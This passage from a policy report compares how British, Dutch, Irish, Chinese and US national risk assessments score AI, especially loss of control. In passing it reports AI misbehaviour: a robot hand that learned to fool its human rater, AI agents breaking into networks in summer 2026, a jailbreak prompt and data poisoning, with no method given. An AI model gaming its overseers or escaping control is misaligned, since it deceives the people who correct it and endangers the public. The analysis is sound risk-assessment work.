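For example, using invented figures, suppose an assessor put the five-year chance of a serious loss-of-control incident at 20% if AI progress takes off and 1% if it doesn't. If take-off had a 5% chance, the overall chance would be 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%, which is in the register's third likelihood band. If take-off had a 30% chance, the overall chance would be 6.7%, which is in the fourth band. The assessor would still have to defend the 20% and the 1%, but readers could see that much of the disagreement was about how fast AI will improve.

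### The case for an acute entry

The government's first public description of AI in the register, in the 2023 edition, presented the technology's implications as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor. Since then, the debate has been about whether the acute risks need their own scenario.

The main reason for adding an acute AI risk to the national assessment is that a department would become responsible for it. Under the system that the Cabinet Office describes, each acute risk has a lead department, which must make sure that plans for response and recovery exist. Officials can then test those plans, as they did in the government's largest ever national pandemic exercise, which gave departments a chance to find problems before a real outbreak.

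An AI incident could involve many more organisations than a flood or a train crash. If AI agents broke into a hospital's computers, the health department would have to keep patients safe, the National Cyber Security Centre would deal with the intrusion, and the AI Security Institute would know most about how the agents behaved. Only the developer might be able to shut the agents down, and it might be in another country. Somebody has to decide in advance who would lead the response.

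Planning for such an incident would also show whether the government had the powers it needed. A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, concluded that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and depended heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected proposals for an emergency "kill switch" for AI models a year later, and argues that a switch could work only with international agreement. Even if so, a response plan would still have to explain what the government would do if a developer couldn't or wouldn't stop its own system.

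Researchers in Australia have used the British method to assess AI risks. In a study described in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five national-scale AI threats, including unreliable behaviour by AI agents. They found that general-purpose AI posed national security risks and that existing protections were inadequate. The study shows that experts can apply the method to AI scenarios, which might seem too speculative to score, but it doesn't show that their scores are accurate.

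### The case for keeping AI separate

Jarvis defended the present arrangement by arguing that the register should contain the scenarios most useful for emergency planning. Other documents can cover AI more broadly. This division makes sense for many AI risks, because a local emergency team can do little about biased hiring software or gradual job losses.

The older method for the national assessment allowed poorly understood risks to be dropped for lack of evidence. A specialist register could also prevent this, because specialists in the science department can keep studying loss of control over AI even if they can't yet give it a credible score.

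The government has also started preparing for AI incidents, even though the register has no entry for them. Besides the £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response, Narayan described new security advice for organisations that use AI agents and a national cyber defence project called Cyber Shield. A register entry does not guarantee good preparation. The register included a pandemic scenario based on influenza, but the country was still poorly prepared for Covid-19.

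These are good reasons to keep the Chronic Risks Analysis and the AI Risk Register, but they don't rule out adding one or two acute scenarios. An incident in which AI agents attack essential services is a good candidate, because it could happen quickly and central government is already preparing for it. Permanent loss of control is harder to justify adding, because nearly all the useful work is preventive. That work could stay with specialists as long as the government published enough about the risk for people to compare it with other risks.

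### What ministers and MPs have said since the summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 made ministers more willing to talk about loss of control in public. The current and previous governments had already acknowledged the risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house. But in October the Cabinet Office named it in a package of new measures and promised to consider whether changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect hospitals and utilities from it.

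The same month, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the Cabinet that AI was the most important thing for ministers to think about. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported this in *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, a summary of a story in The Times, so the exact wording is uncertain. The briefing was part of a roughly annual review of security threats, not a response to an imminent danger.

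On 30 November the prime minister read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. It warned that AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it unless something changed, though the institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* also reports that he told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That increase supports the government's decision to include AI in its cyber attack entries, but those entries were not designed to cover the possible loss of control described in the letter.

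The prime minister also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Two days later, LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* quoted Narayan as "incredibly worried" about that risk. In the same interview, he called Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies a chronic risk, in contrast to the "imminent risks of today".

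In 2023, when Labour was in opposition, the Labour MP Darren Jones complained that the new register "barely mentioned" AI and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. In July 2026, as a minister, he told Parliament about the latest register, which still listed AI as a chronic risk. He had left the government by September, when he called for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Mondaq considered the bill unlikely to become law without the government's support.

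Neither the October measures nor the Downing Street announcement included a new register entry. Ministers were giving AI a very high political priority, but the register, the government's formal comparison of risks, did not include loss of control. This doesn't prove that the register is wrong, because politicians also give AI attention for its economic benefits, and the institute's warning was too uncertain to turn directly into a score. But someone who relied on the register would not know that the prime minister was so concerned.

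Better data on incidents would make a future score easier to defend, and the October package included a promise to look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society, told ITPro that the proposals contained no new power, timetable or duty on AI developers. She also warned that reporting rules might apply only to operators of essential services. Such a scheme could easily have missed the summer's incidents, which all began in testing or development environments and were the kind officials most needed to count.

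## How the Netherlands, Norway, Ireland, China and the European Union place AI

The Netherlands, Ireland and China all mention AI in their national documents, but none gives AI itself a likelihood and an impact score. Dutch analysts treat it mainly as a technology that changes other threats. The Irish government lists it as a risk, and the Chinese government tells officials to monitor it.

Norway and the European Union offer much less to compare. The Norwegian National Security Authority's annual risk report covers deliberate threats to national security, so it doesn't place AI, floods and disease on a common scale. The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 promised an EU-wide risk and threat assessment, but the strategy itself sets out actions and doesn't score risks.

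### How Dutch analysts score a danger

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes and intelligence services assesses risks for the government, whereas in Britain the department responsible for a risk usually does so. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV, its Dutch initials) has seven core members, including the public health institute, the foreign affairs institute Clingendael and both intelligence services.

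ANV's main product is the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022). In June 2026 the Dutch government's international security strategy, *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), confirmed that the assessment and the national security strategy built on it remained the framework for the whole government.

The analysts wrote more than 60 scenarios under nine themes, such as infectious diseases, cyber threats and major accidents. Experts then met in January and February 2022, mostly online because of Covid-19, to judge how much each scenario would damage six national interests:

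- territorial security
- physical safety
- economic security
- ecological security
- social and political stability
- the international legal order and stability

Eighteen criteria measure the damage to these interests. Three of them cover physical safety: deaths, serious injury or chronic illness, and unmet basic needs. Territorial security covers the country's digital infrastructure as well as its land.

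The experts rate each relevant criterion on a five-class scale: limited, substantial, serious, very serious or catastrophic. For harms they can count, each class is ten times larger than the one below. Fewer than 10 deaths or costs under €50 million are limited, and more than 10,000 deaths or costs over €50 billion are catastrophic. Harm to democracy can't be counted this way, so the experts consider how many parts of the constitutional system would suffer, how badly and for how long.

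The analysts then combine the ratings into one overall impact class. A scenario can get a high class even if nobody dies in it. In one scenario, an attack on a cloud service provider does the maximum damage to digital infrastructure and has hardly any other effect, but its overall impact is still classed as very serious.

For likelihood, the experts can work from a percentage or from a description of the evidence, depending on the type of event.

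| Likelihood class | Chance over five years | Description of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 0.05% | No concrete indications; not considered plausible |
| Unlikely | 0.05–0.5% | No concrete indications; somewhat plausible |
| Somewhat likely | 0.5–5% | No concrete indications; plausible |
| Likely | 5–50% | Highly plausible; some indication that it will happen |
| Very likely | 50–100% | Concrete indications that it could happen |

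The Dutch matrix applies its five-year window to both attacks and accidents, so it avoids the British problem of mixing two time periods. It also separates large and rare dangers somewhat better, because its top class for deaths starts about ten times higher than the British one and the upper limit of its lowest likelihood class is a quarter of the British limit.

Risk A in the earlier hypothetical comparison, a 10% chance of 2,000 deaths, would be likely and very serious on the Dutch scales for likelihood and deaths. Risk B, a 0.5% chance of a million deaths, would be catastrophic and on the border between unlikely and somewhat likely. The British matrix puts A first, while the Dutch one would place A higher on likelihood and B higher on impact. The Dutch matrix still wouldn't show that B's expected deaths are 25 times higher, because the catastrophic class has no upper limit.

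ANV doesn't turn its matrix into a single ranking. It suggests reading the matrix for the most likely threats, the most damaging ones, or those that are high in both likelihood and impact. ANV rates only two scenarios as catastrophic, a flood from the sea and a pandemic somewhat worse than Covid-19. Nine are high in both likelihood and impact, including drought, a hurricane, a flu epidemic and the cloud attack. The analysts chose these nine by judgement, without multiplying likelihood by impact, and warn readers not to fixate on them.

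They also advise society to prepare for the most likely threats in the matrix and check its resilience, but for the most damaging ones they see reducing the likelihood as the obvious choice. Prevention is also the natural priority for loss of control over AI.

### Where an AI scenario would go

No scenario in the 2022 matrix is named for AI, but in one of them Russia inflames Dutch arguments about refugees and Covid-19 with the help of deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos fabricated with AI. The experts rated this scenario serious and very likely, and it is one of the nine that are high on both counts. The rating does not show how much the deepfakes add to the risk.

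AI is absent partly because the experts finished scoring months before ChatGPT was released. A lack of precedents doesn't explain the absence, since they also scored the disintegration of NATO and the use of nuclear weapons in a conflict between Iran and Saudi Arabia.

An incident in which AI agents break into the networks of several hospitals and telecoms companies might cause few deaths and moderate costs but still get a high impact class for the damage to digital infrastructure, as the cloud attack did. Experts would find it harder to agree on its likelihood. The break-ins of summer 2026 are concrete indications that agents can carry out such attacks, and the Dutch table pairs "concrete indications" with a chance of at least 50%. But strong evidence that such attacks are possible doesn't make a national emergency more likely than not. An expert who started from the description could rate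 the likelihood one or two classes higher than one who started from a percentage.

Permanent loss of control has the opposite difficulty. Experts who saw no concrete indications of it would have to choose between "not considered plausible" (a chance under 0.05%), "somewhat plausible" and "plausible" (0.5–5%). At least a tenfold difference in probability would therefore depend on how they understood the word "plausible". Researchers who disagree about AI would probably also disagree about whether loss of control is plausible.

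The Dutch method has two other categories that might suit AI better. A latent threat does little immediate damage but could have a considerable impact in 10 to 20 years, often after a tipping point that makes the problem very hard to solve. Growing dependence on AI in public services could fit this category. A wildcard is a conceivable but less plausible event with very uncertain consequences and probably a major impact. Many officials seem to see permanent loss of control this way.

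ANV describes latent threats and wildcards in words and leaves them off the matrix. This is a reasonable way to include a danger that nobody can score well in the same assessment as floods and pandemics without making up a number. But readers could easily miss such a danger, because most who want to compare risks will turn to the matrix.

Another limitation is that the scores stay fixed between editions. Russia invaded Ukraine shortly after the experts met. ANV acknowledged that several scenarios had become more likely and that one, the disintegration of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, was already happening. It did not change the scores, because that would have required new scenarios and new expert meetings. For the same reason, no advance in AI since early 2022 has changed a score in that assessment.

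### AI as a driver of other threats

The network covers changes between editions in a separate document, ANV's *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2024), which states that it is not a risk assessment. It reports whether threats are getting better or worse, without estimating new likelihoods or impacts, and its results are meant as a starting point for the next assessment. It found that seven of the nine themes had worsened at least in part.

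Technology has a much larger role here than it had in 2022. The earlier assessment identified four topics that cut across its themes: hybrid threats (hostile acts by states that stop short of war), climate change, the energy transition and tensions in society. By 2024 the analysts described technological change as one of four large transitions affecting national security, along with climate change, geopolitical conflict and economic scarcity. AI is one of seven technologies they examined, along with quantum technology and biotechnology.

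They describe AI's effects under several existing themes. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request, can increase the amount and quality of disinformation. People can also use it to tailor false material to a particular audience or to make a deepfake that holds a conversation. Because the tools are cheap and simple, criminals, extremists and terrorists can use techniques that once required a state's resources.

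Attackers can also use AI to search for weaknesses in the digital systems of critical infrastructure. In 2024 the Netherlands had not yet suffered a cyber attack that seriously disrupted national security, but ANV expected automation and growing dependence on digital systems to increase the danger. Infectious diseases were one of the few themes that had changed little, though the analysts name developments in AI and bioinformatics (the use of computing to study biological data) among those that could increase the risk in the longer term.

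Other effects can occur without an attacker. States are competing for an advantage in AI, and the Netherlands depends on a few large technology companies, any of which could become a single point of failure.

All these effects come from people using AI or countries depending on it. The analysis's chapter on technology has no example of an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. In the terms used by Bengio and colleagues, it covers malicious use and systemic risks but barely addresses malfunctions. The British analysis of chronic risks has the same gap.

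Treating AI as a driver shows that the same technology affects elections, power stations and disease, which a single AI entry on the matrix could not do. But the Dutch matrix can hide even more of AI's contribution than the British one, because each of its middle likelihood classes covers a tenfold range. AI could raise the chance of an attack from 6% to 48% and the attack would still be rated "likely". The wide classes do help to separate rare catastrophes from ordinary emergencies.

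The Dutch security services take much the same approach as the trend analysis. In December 2024, the two intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) published *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). Its subjects include AI in warfare, hackers' use of language models, and dependence on the companies and countries that supply AI.

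The study is organised around the same six interests as the national assessment. The covering letter to Parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024), describes the study's purpose as mapping AI's effect on each interest. This shared list would make it easier to use the findings in a future assessment, since experts would be assessing damage to the same interests.

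### Clingendael's three scenarios

Clingendael went further in November 2025 and wrote scenarios specifically about AI. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the next three to five years, based on expert interviews and a scenario workshop held that spring.

| Scenario | What drives it |
|---|---|
| AI Lights Up the Port of Rotterdam | Open-source AI spreads and gives more power to states and other groups |
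| A Fragile Power (Im)Balance | AI agents become part of every area of life and disrupt it |
| White Flag Festival: Surrender to the AI Gods | The world splits into blocs and the EU depends more heavily on foreign technology |

These descriptions are broad. Even the scenario about increasingly independent AI agents, Clingendael's *Plausible Tomorrow 2*, describes a harm that comes from a choice people made. In it, the United States has put automated judges in its federal criminal courts, supposedly to make them fair and efficient. Leaked documents then reveal that the administration knew the underlying model made rulings more racially biased. The administration could present the system as neutral because outsiders couldn't see how it reached its decisions.

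The scenarios come closer to the Dutch matrix than the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* comes to the British one. The policy chapter, Clingendael's *From Foresight to Execution*, estimates the impact of each scenario on the six national interests. In effect, it supplies something like the matrix's vertical axis. (The match is only rough, since the matrix is for specific events and Clingendael describes whole futures. Somebody would first have to take an event, such as a failure of agents running a port, and write it up separately.)

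Clingendael's *Appendix. Scenarios for the Next Three to Five Years* deliberately gives no likelihoods for the horizontal axis. It distinguishes forecasting what will happen from exploring what could happen, which it calls foresight, and argues that forecasting is impossible in this area and even harmful. This position is awkward because Clingendael is a core member of the ANV network, whose assessment requires a five-year likelihood for every scenario on the matrix. The experts made a rough estimate for the break-up of NATO. If they cannot do the same for AI, it does not belong on the matrix.

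Foresight can still help a government set priorities. Hostile actors use AI to destabilise Europe's information environment in all three futures, so the government has a reason to protect against this without deciding which future is most likely. The report's recommendations concentrate on threats that recur across the futures.

The argument works only for the futures that Clingendael considered. Its *Baseline and Trajectory of AI* explains that the institute chose uncertainties that affect the balance of power between states and other groups, and the Netherlands' ability to act independently. Clingendael's *Taking Stock* limits the study to current trends in narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular kinds of task, and sets aside the arrival of more advanced technologies. This limit was sensible for a short policy study, but it means that a danger's absence from the three scenarios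 is no evidence that the danger is small. A future assessment that relied on them for its AI scenarios would have the same limit, and loss of control could be left out before any expert could score it.

### Ireland's list and China's emergency plan

Ireland has two publications called the National Risk Assessment, which are easy to confuse. The OECD's *Country case study Ireland* distinguishes them. The Department of Defence produces one on a three-year cycle. The office of the Taoiseach, the prime minister, has produced the other almost every year since 2014 to identify and categorise emerging risks. The second is subtitled *Overview of Strategic Risks*, and the OECD dates its latest edition to 2024.

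The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) treats AI as a strategic risk in its own right, although the entry also covers other technologies. It lists 24 risks in five groups, and "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" comes first in the technology group. Cyber security has a separate entry, and so do chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

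Ireland's list has no scores. It puts AI beside housing, the public finances and instability in Northern Ireland, which are so varied that a five-year probability would mean little for most of them. A danger can be listed without the evidence that a matrix requires, so the Irish government could name AI while the British and Dutch governments were still discussing it as part of other risks. But AI's inclusion shows only that the government thinks it deserves attention. Digital exclusion is in the same group, and the list does not show which of the two could do more harm.

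China's *National Emergency Response Plan* sets out who does what in an emergency and does not compare how likely or harmful different dangers are. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued it in February 2025 to replace a framework from 2005.

AI appears once in the plan, in the section on monitoring. Local authorities and government departments must watch for early signs of a possible emergency in many areas, including the weather, infectious diseases, unusual financial activity, data security and "AI safety" (the Chinese term can also mean security). They must also propose warnings and countermeasures.

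The part of the plan that defines emergencies does not mention AI. It divides them into four types: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies, and threats to social order such as terrorism. Cyber and data security incidents count as accidents, and the national internet regulator coordinates the response to them. If AI agents broke into a power company, officials could therefore treat it as a cyber incident and have the regulator coordinate the response. It is less clear who would lead if the main problem was that nobody could shut the agents down. The plan gives only the main examples of each type, so officials could still add such a case.

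The plan does require officials to raise the level of the response decisively when an extreme event of low probability and high risk occurs. This rule avoids much of the trouble with a matrix because nobody has to estimate the probability beforehand, but it takes effect only after the event has begun.

Two months later, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes this speech and suggests how China could build these systems. Its proposal is modeled on frontier safety policies, under which a developer tests a system for dangerous capabilities before release and plans stronger safety measures for each higher level of danger. The paper argues that these policies closely match the preventive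 phases of China's emergency framework.

China grades most emergencies by the harm they cause and how far they spread, so the grade comes after the damage has begun. A capability test could trigger a warning while a dangerous system was still in the laboratory. It would also move much of the responsibility from local officials to AI developers, and the government would need some way to check the developers' results. Neither the emergency plan nor this proposal ranks AI against earthquakes or epidemics, so officials couldn't use either to decide which deserves more money.

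### Why the largest risks are missing

None of these documents has a scored entry for permanent loss of control. Boyd and Wilson see this as part of a wider pattern in which national assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks, those that could set back human civilisation (global catastrophic risks) or threaten humanity's survival.

They tested whether omitting catastrophic risks from national registers could be reasonable by making assumptions that reduce the importance of those risks. They counted only harm to people alive at the time, which excludes the loss of all future generations. They also used substantial discount rates, which give future harm less weight than present harm. At 3% a year, for example, a death in 50 years counts for about 23% of a death today. Even so, they found the risks far more important than their absence from the registers would suggest.

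This counters a common suspicion that people worry about these risks only because they give enormous weight to future generations. It doesn't prove that every catastrophic risk belongs near the top, because the probabilities are still disputed, above all for AI.

The unstated assumptions that Boyd and Wilson criticise can cause the omission, because an assumption that looks like a technical detail can exclude a catastrophe before anyone compares it with other dangers. A hypothetical event that would kill a tenth of the Dutch population, about 1.8 million people, and has a 0.04% chance of happening in five years has 720 expected deaths. An event with a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people has 500. The Dutch matrix would class the second event as "likely" and "very serious", so it would attract attention at once. The first has more expected deaths, but the matrix would class it as "not considered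 plausible", and analysts with room for 60 scenarios might leave it out.

Boyd and Wilson mainly propose that governments settle their assumptions in public before ranking any risks. Governments would first check that their list included all the important risks, including global ones. They would then discuss the time horizon, the treatment of future harm and the choice of scenarios with experts and an informed public. To support this, Boyd and Wilson outline the first part of an interactive tool that would let people change an assumption, see how the risks' positions changed and send their views to the government.

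Such a tool would be most useful for questions of value, such as whether a death in 2070 matters as much as one today. A cabinet office or a panel of engineers can't settle that by expertise, and citizens have as good a claim to answer it as anyone. The tool would help much less with questions of fact. A public meeting can't discover how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and if experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, a better interface will only make the disagreement easier to see. That would still be better than a register that omits the risk.

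The Netherlands can't stop a nuclear war between other countries, and it has little control over AI systems developed in the United States or China. But its analysts already score other events it can't prevent on its own, such as the disintegration of NATO and the reunification of China and Taiwan. They include these events because the consequences would reach the Netherlands and the government could prepare for some of them. A serious AI failure abroad meets the same test, at least in versions where planning could keep hospitals, payments and power supplies working. Including those versions is therefore compatible with the view that a national assessment should stick to what a national government can do something about.

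## The US assessment that set AI beside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

One American document is an exception to Boyd and Wilson's complaint that national assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks. In December 2022 the United States enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess dangers that could set back human civilisation. The research organisation RAND then carried out a study for the Department of Homeland Security. That study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), applies the same questions to AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It does not rank the six or give AI a probability of its own.

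### What Congress ordered

The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, gives the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must work with the president's national security adviser, the Defense Department, NASA, the Geological Survey and other parts of the government. The bill as first introduced gave the task to the president, with help from an interagency committee, but the final version moved it to Homeland Security, which plans for disasters.

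The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years. Each must include experts' estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, Congress asked for those two figures only "where reasonably feasible and credible". Each report must also list possible threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the total risk will rise or fall over the next ten years.

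These terms remove two of the limits that keep catastrophes off other registers: a short time window and a minimum likelihood. The American report must therefore include dangers that may take decades to develop or that are very unlikely.

The Act gives pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples, then adds threats from "emerging technologies" without naming AI. Willis and colleagues covered that category by looking at AI and synthetic biology (the deliberate design or alteration of living things). They gave AI its own chapter but put synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics, although both could make an existing danger worse.

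The second report is due in 2033. A ten-year cycle suits volcanoes, because the risk they pose changes little in that time, but it is slow for AI, and even slower than the British government's timetable for its Chronic Risks Analysis.

The Act also covers preparation. Homeland Security must add an annex to each federal emergency plan, with a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe. The strategy has to work even if several kinds of critical infrastructure are out of action for a long time. (The Strategic National Risk Assessment, which deals with national emergencies more generally, is a separate exercise.)

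### Six dangers on common terms

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on each danger. They asked how the danger could unfold, what harm it could do, how good the evidence was, whether the risk would change over the next decade and what people could do about it. Their findings do not necessarily represent the department's official opinion.

The assessment covers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and reduced human capability, which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. The scale for deaths starts at "millions or fewer" and rises through tens and hundreds of millions to "billions or more". It begins roughly where the British and Dutch scales stop distinguishing between events, so almost everything in those countries' registers would fall in its lowest class, as would Risk B in the earlier hypothetical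 comparison, with its million deaths.

The researchers also included slow harm, such as AI becoming part of critical infrastructure and weakening civilisation over a long period. This meant they did not have to decide whether AI was an acute or a chronic risk before assessing it.

| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; no figure | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
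| Asteroids and comets | An impact causing global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable | Increasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
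| Severe pandemics | No figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, weak on laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | An eruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on their timing and global effects | Constant |

Only the two natural hazards have frequencies that an assessor could use directly in a calculation. At these rates, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption somewhere in the world in 30 years is about 0.2%, and the chance of a globally devastating impact is about 0.0003%. Over five years, the chances are 0.03% and 0.00005%. Both hazards would score 1 on the British likelihood scale, although the eruption is 670 times more likely.

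The range for nuclear war is too wide to help with a ranking. Forecasts of the same event over the same period are closer together. In one set the researchers cite, specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, and forecasters with strong records put it at 0.83%. Even that fourfold gap could move the risk by one band on the British scale.

The assessment's AI chapter cites surveys in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at between 2% and 5%, but the summary table gives no range for AI as it does for nuclear war. There are reasons to trust the nuclear estimates more, since the weapons exist and their direct effects are well understood. But the chance that a leader will use them is also a matter of judgement. A reader who saw only the table could think that nobody had tried to estimate the risk from AI.

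The study is not quite consistent on the direction of AI risk. One table lists the risk as increasing, while the summary describes the amount of change as difficult to determine. The final chapter reconciles the two by describing an upward trend whose pace and limits are deeply uncertain. Nuclear risk is increasing because of growing arsenals, weaker arms control and worse relations between nuclear states. Pandemic hazards are growing because of travel, contact with animals and easier biotechnology, although better vaccines and detection may offset some of the increase.

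### A chart without likelihood

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not centring the comparison on probabilities. The evidence on several of the dangers is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought the dangers arose in such different ways that comparing them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

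The first reason is stronger than the second. National assessments already compare risks as different as storms and terrorist attacks, and a government with one budget has to compare them somehow. But a percentage for AI would look as solid as the one for volcanoes, even though it came from opinion rather than the geological record.

The researchers charted the risks by the geographic extent of the harm and the quality of the evidence, rather than using a likelihood-impact matrix. AI appears on the chart twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks and has goals that conflict with theirs.

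The chart is meant to help officials choose a type of response. For regional, well-understood hazards, such as a small asteroid or a stronger hurricane, FEMA can start with existing warning and evacuation plans. Global or poorly understood hazards need research, new institutions and plans that hold up under many different assumptions. This advice is useful, but a department could easily fall into funding whatever it understands best, making a plan for a well-documented regional flood while commissioning another study of a poorly understood global danger.

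The researchers warn that low confidence is "not a proxy for low probability"; it means that the best current understanding could easily change. AI's poor rating for evidence therefore does not mean that it ranks below a supervolcanic eruption, whose likelihood the researchers can estimate and know to be very small.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

AI is unusual among the six risks because, unlike an asteroid or a pandemic, it has no physical effect of its own and has to act through something else. Willis and colleagues compare it to petrol on a fire. Somebody may use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI may influence an important system in ways that conflict with human goals.

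AI systems can cause harm without anyone intending it. A specification failure occurs when a system's objective does not capture what people want. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab to the observer. A robustness failure occurs when a system malfunctions in conditions unlike those in its training. Either failure is more dangerous when nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

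Nuclear war is the clearest example of how these faults could contribute to another danger. The researchers think AI is much more likely to mislead people than to launch a weapon by itself, which they consider the least likely route to war. For instance, it might falsely report an incoming attack to a leader who then orders retaliation. A government might also start a war because it overestimated AI's ability to find and destroy an enemy's missiles.

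AI could contribute to a pandemic at an earlier stage, by helping somebody design the pathogen. Chemists have already shown that a drug-discovery system can propose new toxic molecules if its objective rewards toxicity. But they stress that turning a design into a weapon still requires equipment and practical skill.

Infrastructure could fail because of an attack or a fault. An attacker might corrupt the data used to train a system that detects intrusions into a power grid, so that it misses the next one. In finance, a fault in new high-speed trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day in 2012, and AI could make larger errors faster than people could reverse them. The researchers thought that whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend mainly on how fragile and connected the systems were, and less on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

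Human disempowerment, in which AI takes over decisions and people can't get them back, is the only outcome in the chapter that does more than make an older danger worse. It is similar to permanent loss of control. The researchers called its likelihood over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could occur in the next 30 years. They also doubted that anyone had explained how losing control of a very capable system would lead to a global catastrophe.

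AI could also reduce several of the six risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development or improving the search for asteroids. The researchers therefore recommend weighing its harms against its benefits, which is unnecessary for a hazard such as a supervolcano.

The researchers' view of AI as an amplifier is hard to reconcile with their advice on emergencies. They consider response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. But if AI causes harm through pandemics and power failures, plans for those events already cover part of the response. Their conclusion makes more sense for human disempowerment, where it is unclear what recovery would involve or who could organise it.

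### Counting the same catastrophe twice

If AI amplifies other threats, some risks fit more than one category in the six-part list. A nuclear war that AI helped cause could count as a nuclear risk, an AI risk or both, and Willis and colleagues discuss this route in both the nuclear and AI chapters. The overlap causes no arithmetic error in their study because they do not add up probabilities. But Congress asked for a total as well as separate figures for each threat, and anyone who added the separate figures to get the total could count the same war twice.

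Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over 30 years is 5%, but would be 3% without AI. The chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 4%, but would be 2% without AI. AI also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. For simplicity, assume that no two of these happen together.

| Method of counting | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
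| By the event that does the damage | 5% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| By whether AI was necessary | 3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Both methods mixed | 5% | 4% | 5% | 14% |

AI ranks last of the three under the first method and first under the second, although both rows describe the same world. The third row attributes to AI all the harm it contributes to but leaves the other entries unchanged, which overstates the total by four points.

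This affects arguments about where AI should rank. Someone who thinks AI ranks too low may be counting all the harm that would not happen without it, while someone who thinks it ranks too high may be counting only the harm not already attributed to nuclear war or pandemics. They could agree on every probability and still rank AI differently. The British register mostly uses the first method, which makes the risk from AI look small.

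Another problem with attributing to AI all the risk that depends on it is that a catastrophe can have several necessary causes. For example, an AI system might report a false attack while missiles are ready to launch within minutes. Without the AI there would be no false report, and with a slower launch procedure the leader would have time to discover the mistake. An assessor of AI and an assessor of nuclear forces could each correctly count the whole risk. Dividing it equally between them would be a convention and would not show which problem to fix.

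For spending decisions, it is better to compare measures than causes. An official can ask how much the total risk would fall if the government improved the warning system, and how much if it slowed the launch procedure. These reductions can't simply be added together either. If each measure alone removed the same two points of risk, doing both would still remove only two, but the official would know that either one was enough.

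### The 30-year judgement and the evidence of 2024

The AI chapter reflects what researchers knew in 2024. Its examples include GPT-4, as well as a popular prompt for bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards and a lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The chapter describes existing AI systems as producing outputs relevant to a single kind of mental task, such as classifying images.

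That description is now well out of date. By May 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), leading systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan multi-step tasks, although their performance was still uneven. The federation is a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project.

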